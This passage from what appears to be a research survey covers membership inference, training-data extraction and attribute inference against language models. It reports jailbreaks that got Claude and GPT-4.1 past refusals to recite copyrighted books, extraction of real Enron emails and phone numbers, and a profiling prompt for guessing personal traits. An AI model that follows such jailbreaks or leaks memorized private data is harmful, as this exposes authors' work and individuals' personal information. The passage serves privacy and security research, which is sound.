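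Other attacks use generated text. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions for each record, about details that general knowledge would not supply. They asked the target model these questions and counted the record as a member if the model answered at least two correctly.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the document |
|---|---|
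| Loss, zlib, Min-K% | The target's log-probabilities for the document |
| Altered copies | The same, for many versions of the document |
| One reference model | The same, plus a similar model trained without the document |
| LiRA | The same, plus many reference models, and so a good idea of the training recipe and data |
| Multiple-choice quiz | Only the target's replies |
| Signals inside the model | The weights |

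### Access to log-probabilities

Most of these attacks need log-probabilities for text that the attacker supplies. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can calculate them, but attackers without the weights depend on what the service returns. A service may return log-probabilities for the tokens it generates but not for the prompt, in which case the attacker cannot simply submit a document and calculate its loss from the response.

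Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, note that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has a setting that returns log-probabilities for the prompt. A company that serves its own model with this setting on can therefore give outsiders the log-probabilities the attack requires. Commercial providers can add or withdraw such options at any time, so a threat model should name the service, the setting and the date the setting was checked.

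Access labels can't replace that check, because papers use them differently. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) calls access to a model's scores "black-box", while *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "grey-box".

### Benchmarks split by date

Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new membership attacks on language models in 2024 alone. Most were tested in a way that could not show whether they worked. Because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, researchers treated old documents from popular sources as likely members and documents written after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, combines Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after January 2023. Researchers reported AUCs of up to about 0.8 on such sets.

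The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a passage from WikiMIA about a Chinese balloon over North America in early 2023. Anyone can tell from the date that a model trained earlier didn't train on that article.

Meeus and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and never queries the target model, to separate members from non-members in six data sets that more than ten papers had used. It often beat the published attacks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier of this kind identified 94.7% of members in WikiMIA at a 5% false-positive rate.

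Researchers still report results on WikiMIA. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a model's attention patterns, the internal weights that set how much each token draws on the others, and reports an AUC of 0.996 on a version of the benchmark. The attack may well pick up something real, but the benchmark cannot show how much of the score comes from the model.

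Duan and colleagues avoided the gap in dates by using documents from the Pile, a public text collection whose makers had set some documents aside for testing. They attacked the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the rest of the Pile. Almost every AUC was below 0.6, and the exception was GitHub code, where one attack reached 0.717. They offer two explanations. First, the models were trained for about one pass over a huge collection, which leaves little trace of any one document. Second, the line between members and non-members is blurry, because on average 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the held-out Wikipedia passages, and 76.9% of those in the held-out GitHub code, also appeared in the training data.

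When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training document, the attacks also classed it as a non-member, often with more confidence than they did a real non-member. An insurer whose copy of a patient's notes differs slightly from the hospital's could therefore get the wrong answer even if the model had memorized the hospital's version.

Removing the overlapping documents creates another difference between the groups. Suppose a rare document has two copies. If both fall into the training set, deduplication leaves one, but if both fall into the test set and researchers check that set only against the training set, both remain. Wang and colleagues report that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some sets cleaned this way.

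Developers shuffle the data before training, so the documents a model trained on just before a saved checkpoint come from the same distribution as those it was due to train on just afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore took a Pythia checkpoint at step 97,000 and used the earlier documents as members and the later ones as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Six published attacks on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. However, the standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a true AUC of 0.52.

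Shi and colleagues got somewhat higher scores with a different kind of control. They tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality, and excluded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. The simple zlib attack did as well as any other, but it averaged only 0.59 on pre-training data, the web text, books and code that a model trains on first. Curated maths problems raised the overall average. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the gap between random guessing and the best attack.

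### LiRA with thousands of reference models

These weak results could mean that models leak little about membership or that the attacks were poor. Hayes and colleagues tried to find out which by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had attempted on language models. They trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million examples from C4, a public collection of web text.

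For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC did not rise steadily with model size. It was highest for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the largest. Adding reference models helped at first, but going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

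Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, and 713 of them were. Half of the pool were members, so being in this group raised a document's odds of membership by a factor of only about 2.5. If one candidate in a hundred were a member and that factor still held, about 2.5% of the top-rated documents would be members. LiRA's prediction for many documents could also flip if the model was trained with a different random seed.

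Hayes and colleagues found that membership inference worked much better when models trained on the same data more than once. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data. The AUC rose to 0.744 when they trained the same design for two passes on half as much data. For a larger model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

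### The OLMo 2 experiment

Banaei and colleagues measured directly what training on a document does to a model. An ideal experiment would compare a model trained with the document to an identical one trained without it. They could approximate this affordably because AI2 has released the data, code and random seeds for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. AI2 has also released a checkpoint from before mid-training, its name for the last 50 billion tokens of general training. Banaei and colleagues started from that checkpoint and repeated mid-training in AI2's exact order, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They used AI2's released model, which had trained without those documents, for comparison.

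They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, were similar in length and were about equally hard for the model to predict before that stage of training began. A coin flip decided which one went into training. The inserted text made up 0.135% of the tokens. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was inserted once and a search of AI2's training data had found no matching run of 40 or more words.

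Training once on a document raised the model's log-probability for it by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, which makes each token about 2% more likely on average. The effect was small but consistent, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

An attacker has to decide whether a document was in the training data without knowing its partner's score. Banaei and colleagues gave the attacker four levels of help. The first was no reference model. The second was the released checkpoint from before the stage, which anyone can download. The third was a model retrained on the same recipe with the data in a different order, and AI2 had already released one. The fourth was the exact twin, which no real attacker would have. The table gives their results, with precision calculated from the share of members caught.

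| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision if 50% of candidates are members | Precision if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | 58% | 1.4% |
| Released checkpoint | 0.603 | 1.3% | 57% | 1.3% |
| Retrained, different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 79% | 3.6% |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 79% | 3.7% |

Suppose the attacker has the exact twin as a reference model and 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are members. The attack flags about 4 members and 99 non-members, so about 96% of its flags are wrong, even with help that doesn't exist outside the laboratory. Without a reference model, its precision is 1.4%, barely above the 1% expected from picking candidates at random.

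The AUC of 0.519 also helps to explain the earlier null results. Banaei and colleagues tested almost 5,000 member and almost 5,000 non-member documents, enough to show that the plain loss carries a real signal that is too weak to be useful. A smaller test could not have distinguished that signal from chance.

#### Why one document is hard to identify

The average gain of 0.0221 is smaller than its standard deviation across pairs, 0.0309, so many members look like non-members. Part of the variation comes from the other inserted documents. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the inserted tokens, and training on them made the model better at scientific papers in general. Papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted gained 0.0421 per token over the twin, more than the 0.0232 that came from inserting a paper. An attacker who compares the target with a reference and sees a gain may be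 detecting the topic rather than membership.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document removes some of this problem. With the exact twin, the attack then catches 52% of the inserted Stack Exchange posts at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. If 1% of the posts tested were members, about 34% of those flagged would be members. Banaei and colleagues also divided each document's score by an estimate of its noise. Both refinements together raised the share of members caught to 31.4% overall with the twin and 20.2% with the retrained model. They added these analyses after fixing their original plan. An attacker would also need known non-members of each kind of document.

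Scoring more of a document improved membership inference up to a point. For long arXiv papers, scoring the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587 and scoring 4,096 tokens gave 0.726. Scoring the rest of the paper barely increased the AUC.

#### Detecting a collection

Averaging over documents cancels much of the variation between them. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for a test with 80% power at the 5% level. Such a test would detect a collection that was in the training data four times out of five and would wrongly accuse the developer one time in twenty. The number follows from

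n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²,

where d is the average gain divided by its standard deviation, about 0.71, and z₁ and z₂ are 1.645 and 0.842 for these two error rates. The result is just over 12, which rounds up to 13. The retrained model needs 14 pairs and the released checkpoint 87. One false accusation in twenty is a lot if the next step is a lawsuit. The same formula gives about 31 pairs for one in a thousand, still a modest number for a newspaper or a publisher.

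The formula assumes that the non-members are comparable to the documents being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data with Stack Exchange posts, and the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging over more documents doesn't fix this error, because the difference in topic remains.

#### Repetition and later training

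Some arXiv papers went in several times. The gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and identification became much easier.

| Copies | Average gain per token | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

Each of the repeated groups has only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determine the threshold, and the figures in the last column are approximate. With eight copies, precision at a 1% base rate would be about 44%. People whose text appears in many places are therefore likely to be the most exposed to membership inference, and a differential-privacy guarantee for single sequences protects them least.

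A document's effect on the model fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak gain by the end. Yet they were about as easy to detect in the final model as documents inserted late, because updates get smaller as the stage goes on, so the late documents had less effect to begin with. Banaei and colleagues warn that this balance depends on the training schedule.

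Turning the model into a chat assistant didn't remove the evidence either. Banaei and colleagues put both the treated model and its twin through AI2's full post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations, from human or automated preferences and from tasks with checkable answers. At the stage that matches AI2's released assistant, 89% of the average gain remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate went from 3.8% to 4.7%. Stack Exchange posts had been especially exposed, but most of that difference disappeared as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745. An attacker would still need log-probabilities for raw text, which a chat service may not provide.

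The experiment covers one small model and the last part of its training. It also favours the attacker, because every inserted document started at the beginning of a training window, as it does when the attacker scores it, and because the retrained reference model shared AI2's exact mix of data, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. But Banaei and colleagues did not test attacks that use gradients or the model's internal activations, so a stronger attack may exist.

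### Whether an attack can prove training

Copyright owners would like to use membership attacks as evidence that a model was trained on their work. Zhang and colleagues argue that they can't, because nobody can show the attack's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag a model that was not trained on the owner's document but is otherwise like the real one. Calculating that rate would mean retraining the model without the document, probably many times. Outsiders don't know the data or training method behind a commercial model, and even if they did, retraining it would be prohibitively expensive.

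Some researchers estimate a membership inference attack's false positive rate by testing it on documents written after the training data was collected. Those documents differ in date from the training data, so the attack may be detecting dates rather than membership. Even a perfect match in topic and date would not be enough, because the false positive rate can vary between documents. Suppose an attack flags articles with a low loss, and half of all training runs without a certain article would still give it a low loss, while other articles left out of training always get a high one. Tests on the other articles would find no false positives, yet the attack would wrongly flag this article in half of the runs that excluded it.

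Others adjust the non-members to remove the bias, but Zhang and colleagues think the resulting test is too weak to be of much use. The third approach compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. The objection is that other sites quote and summarise the published article, so a model could favour that version without having trained on the article itself.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on particular data. An owner can plant a random canary, add a watermark before publishing, or get the model to reproduce a long passage. The canary gives an exact error rate. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article, later ranks all the possible numbers by the model's loss, and finds the real one among the lowest 1,000. If the model had not trained on it, the chance of that would be at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million.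 The canary method works only if the owner planted the number in advance.

Later experiments qualify the argument by Zhang and colleagues, but their objection still holds for closed models. The OLMo 2 results show that somebody with a public training recipe can build a reference almost as good as the twin, and can then estimate error rates that Zhang and colleagues call impossible to estimate for a commercial model. But the test also wrongly declared arXiv papers that were never inserted to be members, which is a clear example of the kind of error they had in mind.

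It also concerns proof to a third party. An insurer who wants to raise someone's premium doesn't have to convince a judge and may act on a 60% guess. A threat model for privacy should therefore include membership attacks even if they would fail in court.

### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune a public model on their own documents. They usually have far fewer documents than a pre-training run uses, and they train on them several times. An attacker can use the original model as a reference, since it is identical to the target except for the fine-tuning. A comparable reference is very hard to obtain for pre-training data.

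Chen, Du and colleagues tested attacks in this setting on eleven data sets. In one analysis, they fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for three passes over 10,000 educational texts. Its average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members from the same source. The difference, 0.062, is nearly three times the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. The fall on non-members is the part of the change that comes from the model learning the subject.

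This general learning hides the traces of individual documents, because large improvements on a few technical terms can dominate the average. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore slide a short window along the document and compare the two models' losses within it. Each position casts one vote for or against membership, however large the difference, so a single extreme token can't outweigh the rest. The attack then combines the votes from windows of several sizes. Averaged over the eleven data sets, its AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%.

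At a 50% base rate this gives a precision of 94%. At 1% it gives about 13%, more than three times the figure for the exact twin in the OLMo 2 experiment with a single threshold. The higher base rate may be more realistic here. If a housing charity fine-tunes a model on its case notes, a landlord who knows that a tenant went to the charity for help already has a good chance of being right in guessing that the tenant's notes were in the training data.

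The quiz attack indicates that withholding log-probabilities doesn't remove the risk of membership inference. Chen, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through their provider, on half of each of several data sets and kept the other half as non-members. The average AUC was 0.873 across security news, fiction, film data and synthetic medical records. These models are now old, and the results concern records that the researchers had just added, so they do not show what the providers used for pre-training. Defences based on instructions, filtering and differential privacy weakened the attack but did not stop it.

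The quiz can have low precision despite its AUC of 0.873. If every question has four options, as in the examples Chen, Ma and colleagues print, a model that guesses blindly will get at least two of four right about 26% of the time. At a 1% base rate, even an attack that caught every member would then have a precision of less than 4%. Requiring four correct answers cuts the chance of passing by guessing to 1 in 256, but the attack then misses more members. An attacker with time to write more questions could do better still, so a limit on queries matters for this attack even where the service returns only text.

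## Extraction tests on open and production models

A membership attacker must already have the document being tested, while an extraction attacker tries to get text they don't have. This can work only if the model has memorized the text, meaning that training has stored the passage in the weights, so that the model gives it an unusually high probability. Models memorize only part of their training text. Extraction means that a model outputs a memorized passage in reply to a prompt, and some memorized passages are very hard to extract.

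How hard extraction is depends on the attacker's goal. In untargeted extraction, any memorized text will do, so the attacker can generate a lot of output and keep whatever looks real. In targeted extraction, the attacker wants a particular passage or one person's details, and a model that outputs hundreds of people's phone numbers may still not output the one a stalker wants.

### The 50-token test

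Researchers usually test for memorization with a 100-token passage known to be in the training data. They give the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 English words), take its most likely next token at every step, and count a success if the output matches the remaining 50 tokens exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this split as the common one.

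A yes-or-no test misses passages that the model would print only some of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability that the model produces the exact continuation:

p = Pr(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × Pr(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × Pr(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉).

If a model gives each token in a 50-token continuation a 90% chance, the probability p of generating the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens, p is 0.0027%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens takes an average of about 87% per token. At this cutoff, the text comes out about once in a thousand attempts. A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a p of about 35% in one of Meta's early Llama models, so it would come out about once in three attempts.

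These counts understate an attacker's difficulty, because the tester has the original text and the attacker doesn't. After 1,000 attempts at a p of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that the passage has appeared at least once, but the attacker would have to pick it out of a thousand continuations and would also need the 50 tokens that come before it. Researchers call the 50-token test "discoverable extraction", but it is a check by someone who already has all of the text, such as a developer auditing a model before release.

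### Memorized text and good guesses

A model can also produce the right words without having memorized them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd test in which a chatbot was given a passage and told to repeat it. The chatbot repeated training text and new text equally well. The problem also affects serious methods. An earlier study searched for a prompt that would make a model print a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and counted the result as extraction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used the same search to get Llama 2 13B to print something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

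Their remedy is to run the same test on controls, comparable texts that were not in the training data. With N controls, a candidate passage gets the value

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

With 999 controls, a passage that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible. If the controls are comparable, a tester who claims memorization only at 0.01 or below will wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members.

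Short passages do badly on this test. OLMo 2 32B, a larger relative of the model in the OLMo 2 experiment, reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data. The rate for the controls was about 24% as high, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably guesses. The true share of guesses could be higher. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest using entries from after the training cutoff as controls for older Wikipedia entries, which brings back the date problem that spoiled many membership benchmarks.

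The same comparison can reveal memorization that the 0.1% cutoff misses. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books with a matched book from outside the training data, the calibrated probability cutoffs for Llama 3.1 70B fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can therefore be evidence of memorization even though nobody could sample the model often enough to see it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues call text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison and the model will almost certainly print it within a realistic number of queries, which is the condition that matters for a threat model.

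### Early attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early attack. The team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, used membership scores to pick out likely training text, and recovered hundreds of training sequences word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document.

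Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found an instruction that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. Most of the resulting output was nonsense, but a small part was text copied from the training data. According to the summary in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the attack made ChatGPT produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. Nasr and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large stand-in collection. The attack was untargeted, so the attacker could not choose whose text came out.

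Since then, providers have trained models to refuse requests to recite protected text and have added filters that check model output. Some services also return less information. According to a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the APIs for GPT-4 and Gemini return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while those for GPT-5 and Claude return none. Withholding probabilities makes it harder to rank candidate passages, but it doesn't prevent a model from outputting them.

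### Thirteen books and four commercial services

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They used the providers' paid interfaces and saw only text, not probabilities. Eleven of the thirteen books they tried were still under copyright in the United States. Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized most of the thirteen, so the sample favours extraction.

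Each attempt began with a request to continue a short opening from the book, typically its first sentence or two. If the reply matched a long enough stretch of the original, the researchers repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that automatically tried up to 10,000 variations of the request to get past the refusals.

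Ahmed and colleagues then compared the output with the book. They joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and counted only the words that matched. This excludes chance similarities but probably also misses some copying. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Service | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
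|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

Claude also printed more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most combinations of book and service yielded 10% or less, and no service printed any of *The Duchess War*, one of the thirteen books. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok printed is about 3,700 words.

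As a check, Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the services could continue it. This result and the length of the recovered passages make memorization by far the most likely explanation for the results. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of evidence as proof of training.

The table doesn't rank the providers, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each service and reported the most successful runs. They say explicitly that their results don't show which model memorizes more. The obstacles to extraction did differ, however. GPT-4.1 always eventually refused, usually at the end of the first chapter, while Grok refused for only one book. In early trials, Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty reply and a link to a page about copyright recitation, until the researchers changed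 their settings. After the jailbreak, and with suitable settings, Claude kept generating text.

The researchers told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. Providers often retire and update models, so these figures, which describe four services in one month, may not apply to later versions.

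### A whole book from Llama 3.1 70B

A tester who has the weights can do more with less effort. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half of the window given the first. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 windows. The small steps matter because nobody outside the developer knows where the training software cut the text.

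Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the exception and had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and got back nearly the whole book. The procedure was deterministic, so repeating it should give the same result.

They could do this because they controlled how the model generated text. They used beam search, which the commercial services didn't offer. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at each step and develops the most probable ones, so a single unlucky token doesn't make the output diverge from the passage. The researchers also used a version of Llama that continues text, whereas a chat assistant tends to answer the user. The 50-token test therefore fails on most chat assistants even if they have memorized the passage.

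An attacker who controls generation can also need fewer attempts than the 1/p estimate suggests. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note that, in later work, passages with a probability of about 0.1% often came out nearly word for word in one try. An attacker with the weights may therefore need one attempt where a customer using random sampling would need about a thousand. Refusals and filters can't stop the attacker either, because he runs the software himself.

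Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write of the expense that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." But a patient's notes aren't for sale, so an attacker who wants them might well pay $120 to extract them.

### Picking the true continuation

An attacker who wants private text has no original to compare the model's output with, unlike someone extracting *Harry Potter*. The attacker could generate several continuations and use a membership score to choose among them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested how much these scores help an attacker who can see the model's probabilities but not its weights.

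Researchers took 1,000 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, each of which appeared in it only once. For each passage, they gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens and generated 20 candidate continuations. Choosing the candidate that the model rated most probable gave the exact original for 50.8% of the passages. The best of ten more elaborate scores reached 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%. The small gain makes sense because many membership scores correct for differences in how predictable documents are, which matters less when all 20 candidates continue the same text.

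About half of the attacker's choices were therefore wrong, and a second test measured how well scores could identify the right ones. With a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, plain probability identified 37.2% of the right ones. The best score, which compares how probable the continuation is with and without its opening, identified 40.9%. With either score, nearly nine in ten of the accepted continuations would be correct. This share again depends on the base rate, and the benchmark's designers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. If only 5% of the attacker's choices were right, about 30% of those he accepted at the same threshold would be correct. He would also need some known right and wrong examples to set the threshold.

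Larger models produced exact continuations more often. The share rose from 19.8% for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters to 70.6% for GPT-J, a related model with 6 billion. In the Pythia family, it rose from 29.8% at 410 million parameters to 62.5% at 6.9 billion.

### Real email addresses and phone numbers

Makhlouf and colleagues tested whether models would reveal email addresses and phone numbers, which represent the short details people most want to keep private better than 50-token passages do. They used seven models with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The Pile includes the Enron emails, a public archive of an energy company's messages, so the researchers could check the models' outputs against 86,689 real addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers.

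The attacker could read the model's replies but not its probabilities. In one version, the attacker knew only what an email looks like and sent the model a header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank. With 5,000 such prompts, GPT-J produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses and about 4,600 other strings that looked like addresses. Some of those may belong to people elsewhere in the Pile, but the model probably invented many of them. Only 7.5% of the address-like strings were verifiably real, and the proportion was lower for smaller models.

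Larger models leaked more here too. The Pythia models share training data and design, which makes the effect of size easy to isolate. With blank headers, they leaked 6 real addresses at 160 million parameters, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion.

Prompting GPT-J with the first twelve words of real training emails produced 413 real addresses, not many more than the blank header did. It made a larger difference for phone numbers, which rose from 76 to 180. Repetition mattered far more than knowing real training text. The table combines the results from all 315,000 prompts.

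| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The models produced three of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once. Even these may not have been memorized, because many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com and a model can guess them. A correct guess still exposes the person's address, but removing one email from the training data wouldn't prevent it.

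Fine-tuning carries much greater risk. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on about 16,500 emails, including 2,000 with phone numbers that they later tried to extract. Their attacker knew the text of an email up to the phone number and asked the model to continue. When an email appeared once in the fine-tuning data, the Llama model gave the correct number 33.5% of the time and the Qwen model 44.8%. When it appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

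These rates are much higher than the 1.4% for phone numbers that appeared once in the Pile, probably in part because a few thousand emails influence a fine-tuned model far more than a model trained on the whole Pile. The attacker also knew exactly what came before each number. But Al Sahili and colleagues used Enron emails too, which have been public for years, so the two models may have seen some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

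### A famous book and one person's notes

The attacker in Ahmed and colleagues' study needed little beyond an account, some money and the first sentence of a novel. Most differences between a novel and a patient's notes make the attack harder. A private note may appear only once in the training data, whereas thousands of websites quote a popular book. An outsider can look up how a book opens but rarely knows the exact words that come before a stranger's diagnosis, and can't check whether the model invented the answer.

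None of these gives complete protection. Standard forms give the attacker much of the prior text, since everyone at a clinic knows which heading precedes a diagnosis. A signature block repeats a phone number in every message its owner sends. An attacker can check an email address by writing to it, but has no equally easy way to check a diagnosis. Each benchmark passage that Al Sahili and colleagues used appeared only once in the Pile, yet GPT-Neo completed half of them exactly. The passages were unusually easy, but the result shows that a single appearance can be enough for extraction.

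Models can also leak private data in short strings. Researchers require matches of at least 50 tokens because a model can produce ten tokens of ordinary prose by chance. But ten random digits are almost impossible to guess, so a model that prints someone's phone number after the right prompt has very probably memorized it. An audit that counts only matches of 50 tokens or more would miss a phone number leaked on its own.

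A threat model for extraction should therefore specify how much of the surrounding text the attacker knows, how many queries they can make, how often the data appears in training, and whether they can recognise a correct answer. An outsider with no surrounding text is unlikely to extract a detail that appears once in a huge pre-training collection. A former employee who remembers the wording of case notes has a much better chance against a model that a housing charity has fine-tuned on those notes.

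### What a failed test leaves open

When GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of a book, Ahmed and colleagues restarted at the beginning of each later chapter. This recovered more text, so the model had memorized more than it produced before refusing. Refusals were inconsistent, and a request that failed sometimes worked later. Results also differed between products that used the same model family. The researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's website, which they could not do reliably through OpenAI's API.

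Small changes to an attack can matter just as much on open models. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (Yash More, 2024) found that attackers could extract different pieces of training text by changing the prompt or by targeting smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Combining these attacks extracted up to twice as much text, even when the training data had been deduplicated. A developer who tests only the final model with one prompt may therefore miss half of what a persistent attacker could extract, particularly if the developer has also published smaller versions or earlier checkpoints.

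A failed extraction is also very weak evidence about membership, because most training text is not extractable. An insurer who fails to extract a patient's notes from a model learns almost nothing about whether the notes were in the training data. The failure doesn't give the patient much reassurance either, since a better prompt might still extract the notes.

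## Inferring personal facts from what people write

In the newer kind of attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to guess facts about someone from what they have written. The private information is in the person's own words.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't mention a place, but GPT-4 answered that the writer was from Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

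The attacker needs text the victim wrote, such as public posts, leaked messages or a chat log. He also needs a capable model, which can be any he chooses, including one he downloads. He needs some way to check the answers, because a model can produce a confident guess about a stranger whether or not the text supports it. He doesn't need access to any system the victim uses, and Makhlouf and colleagues class the attack as black-box.

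### 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and recording what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, location, place of birth and relationship status. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

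The attack is a single prompt. In one version, from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), the attacker tells the model it is an expert in online profiling, proposes a guessing game, and asks for reasoning followed by three guesses.

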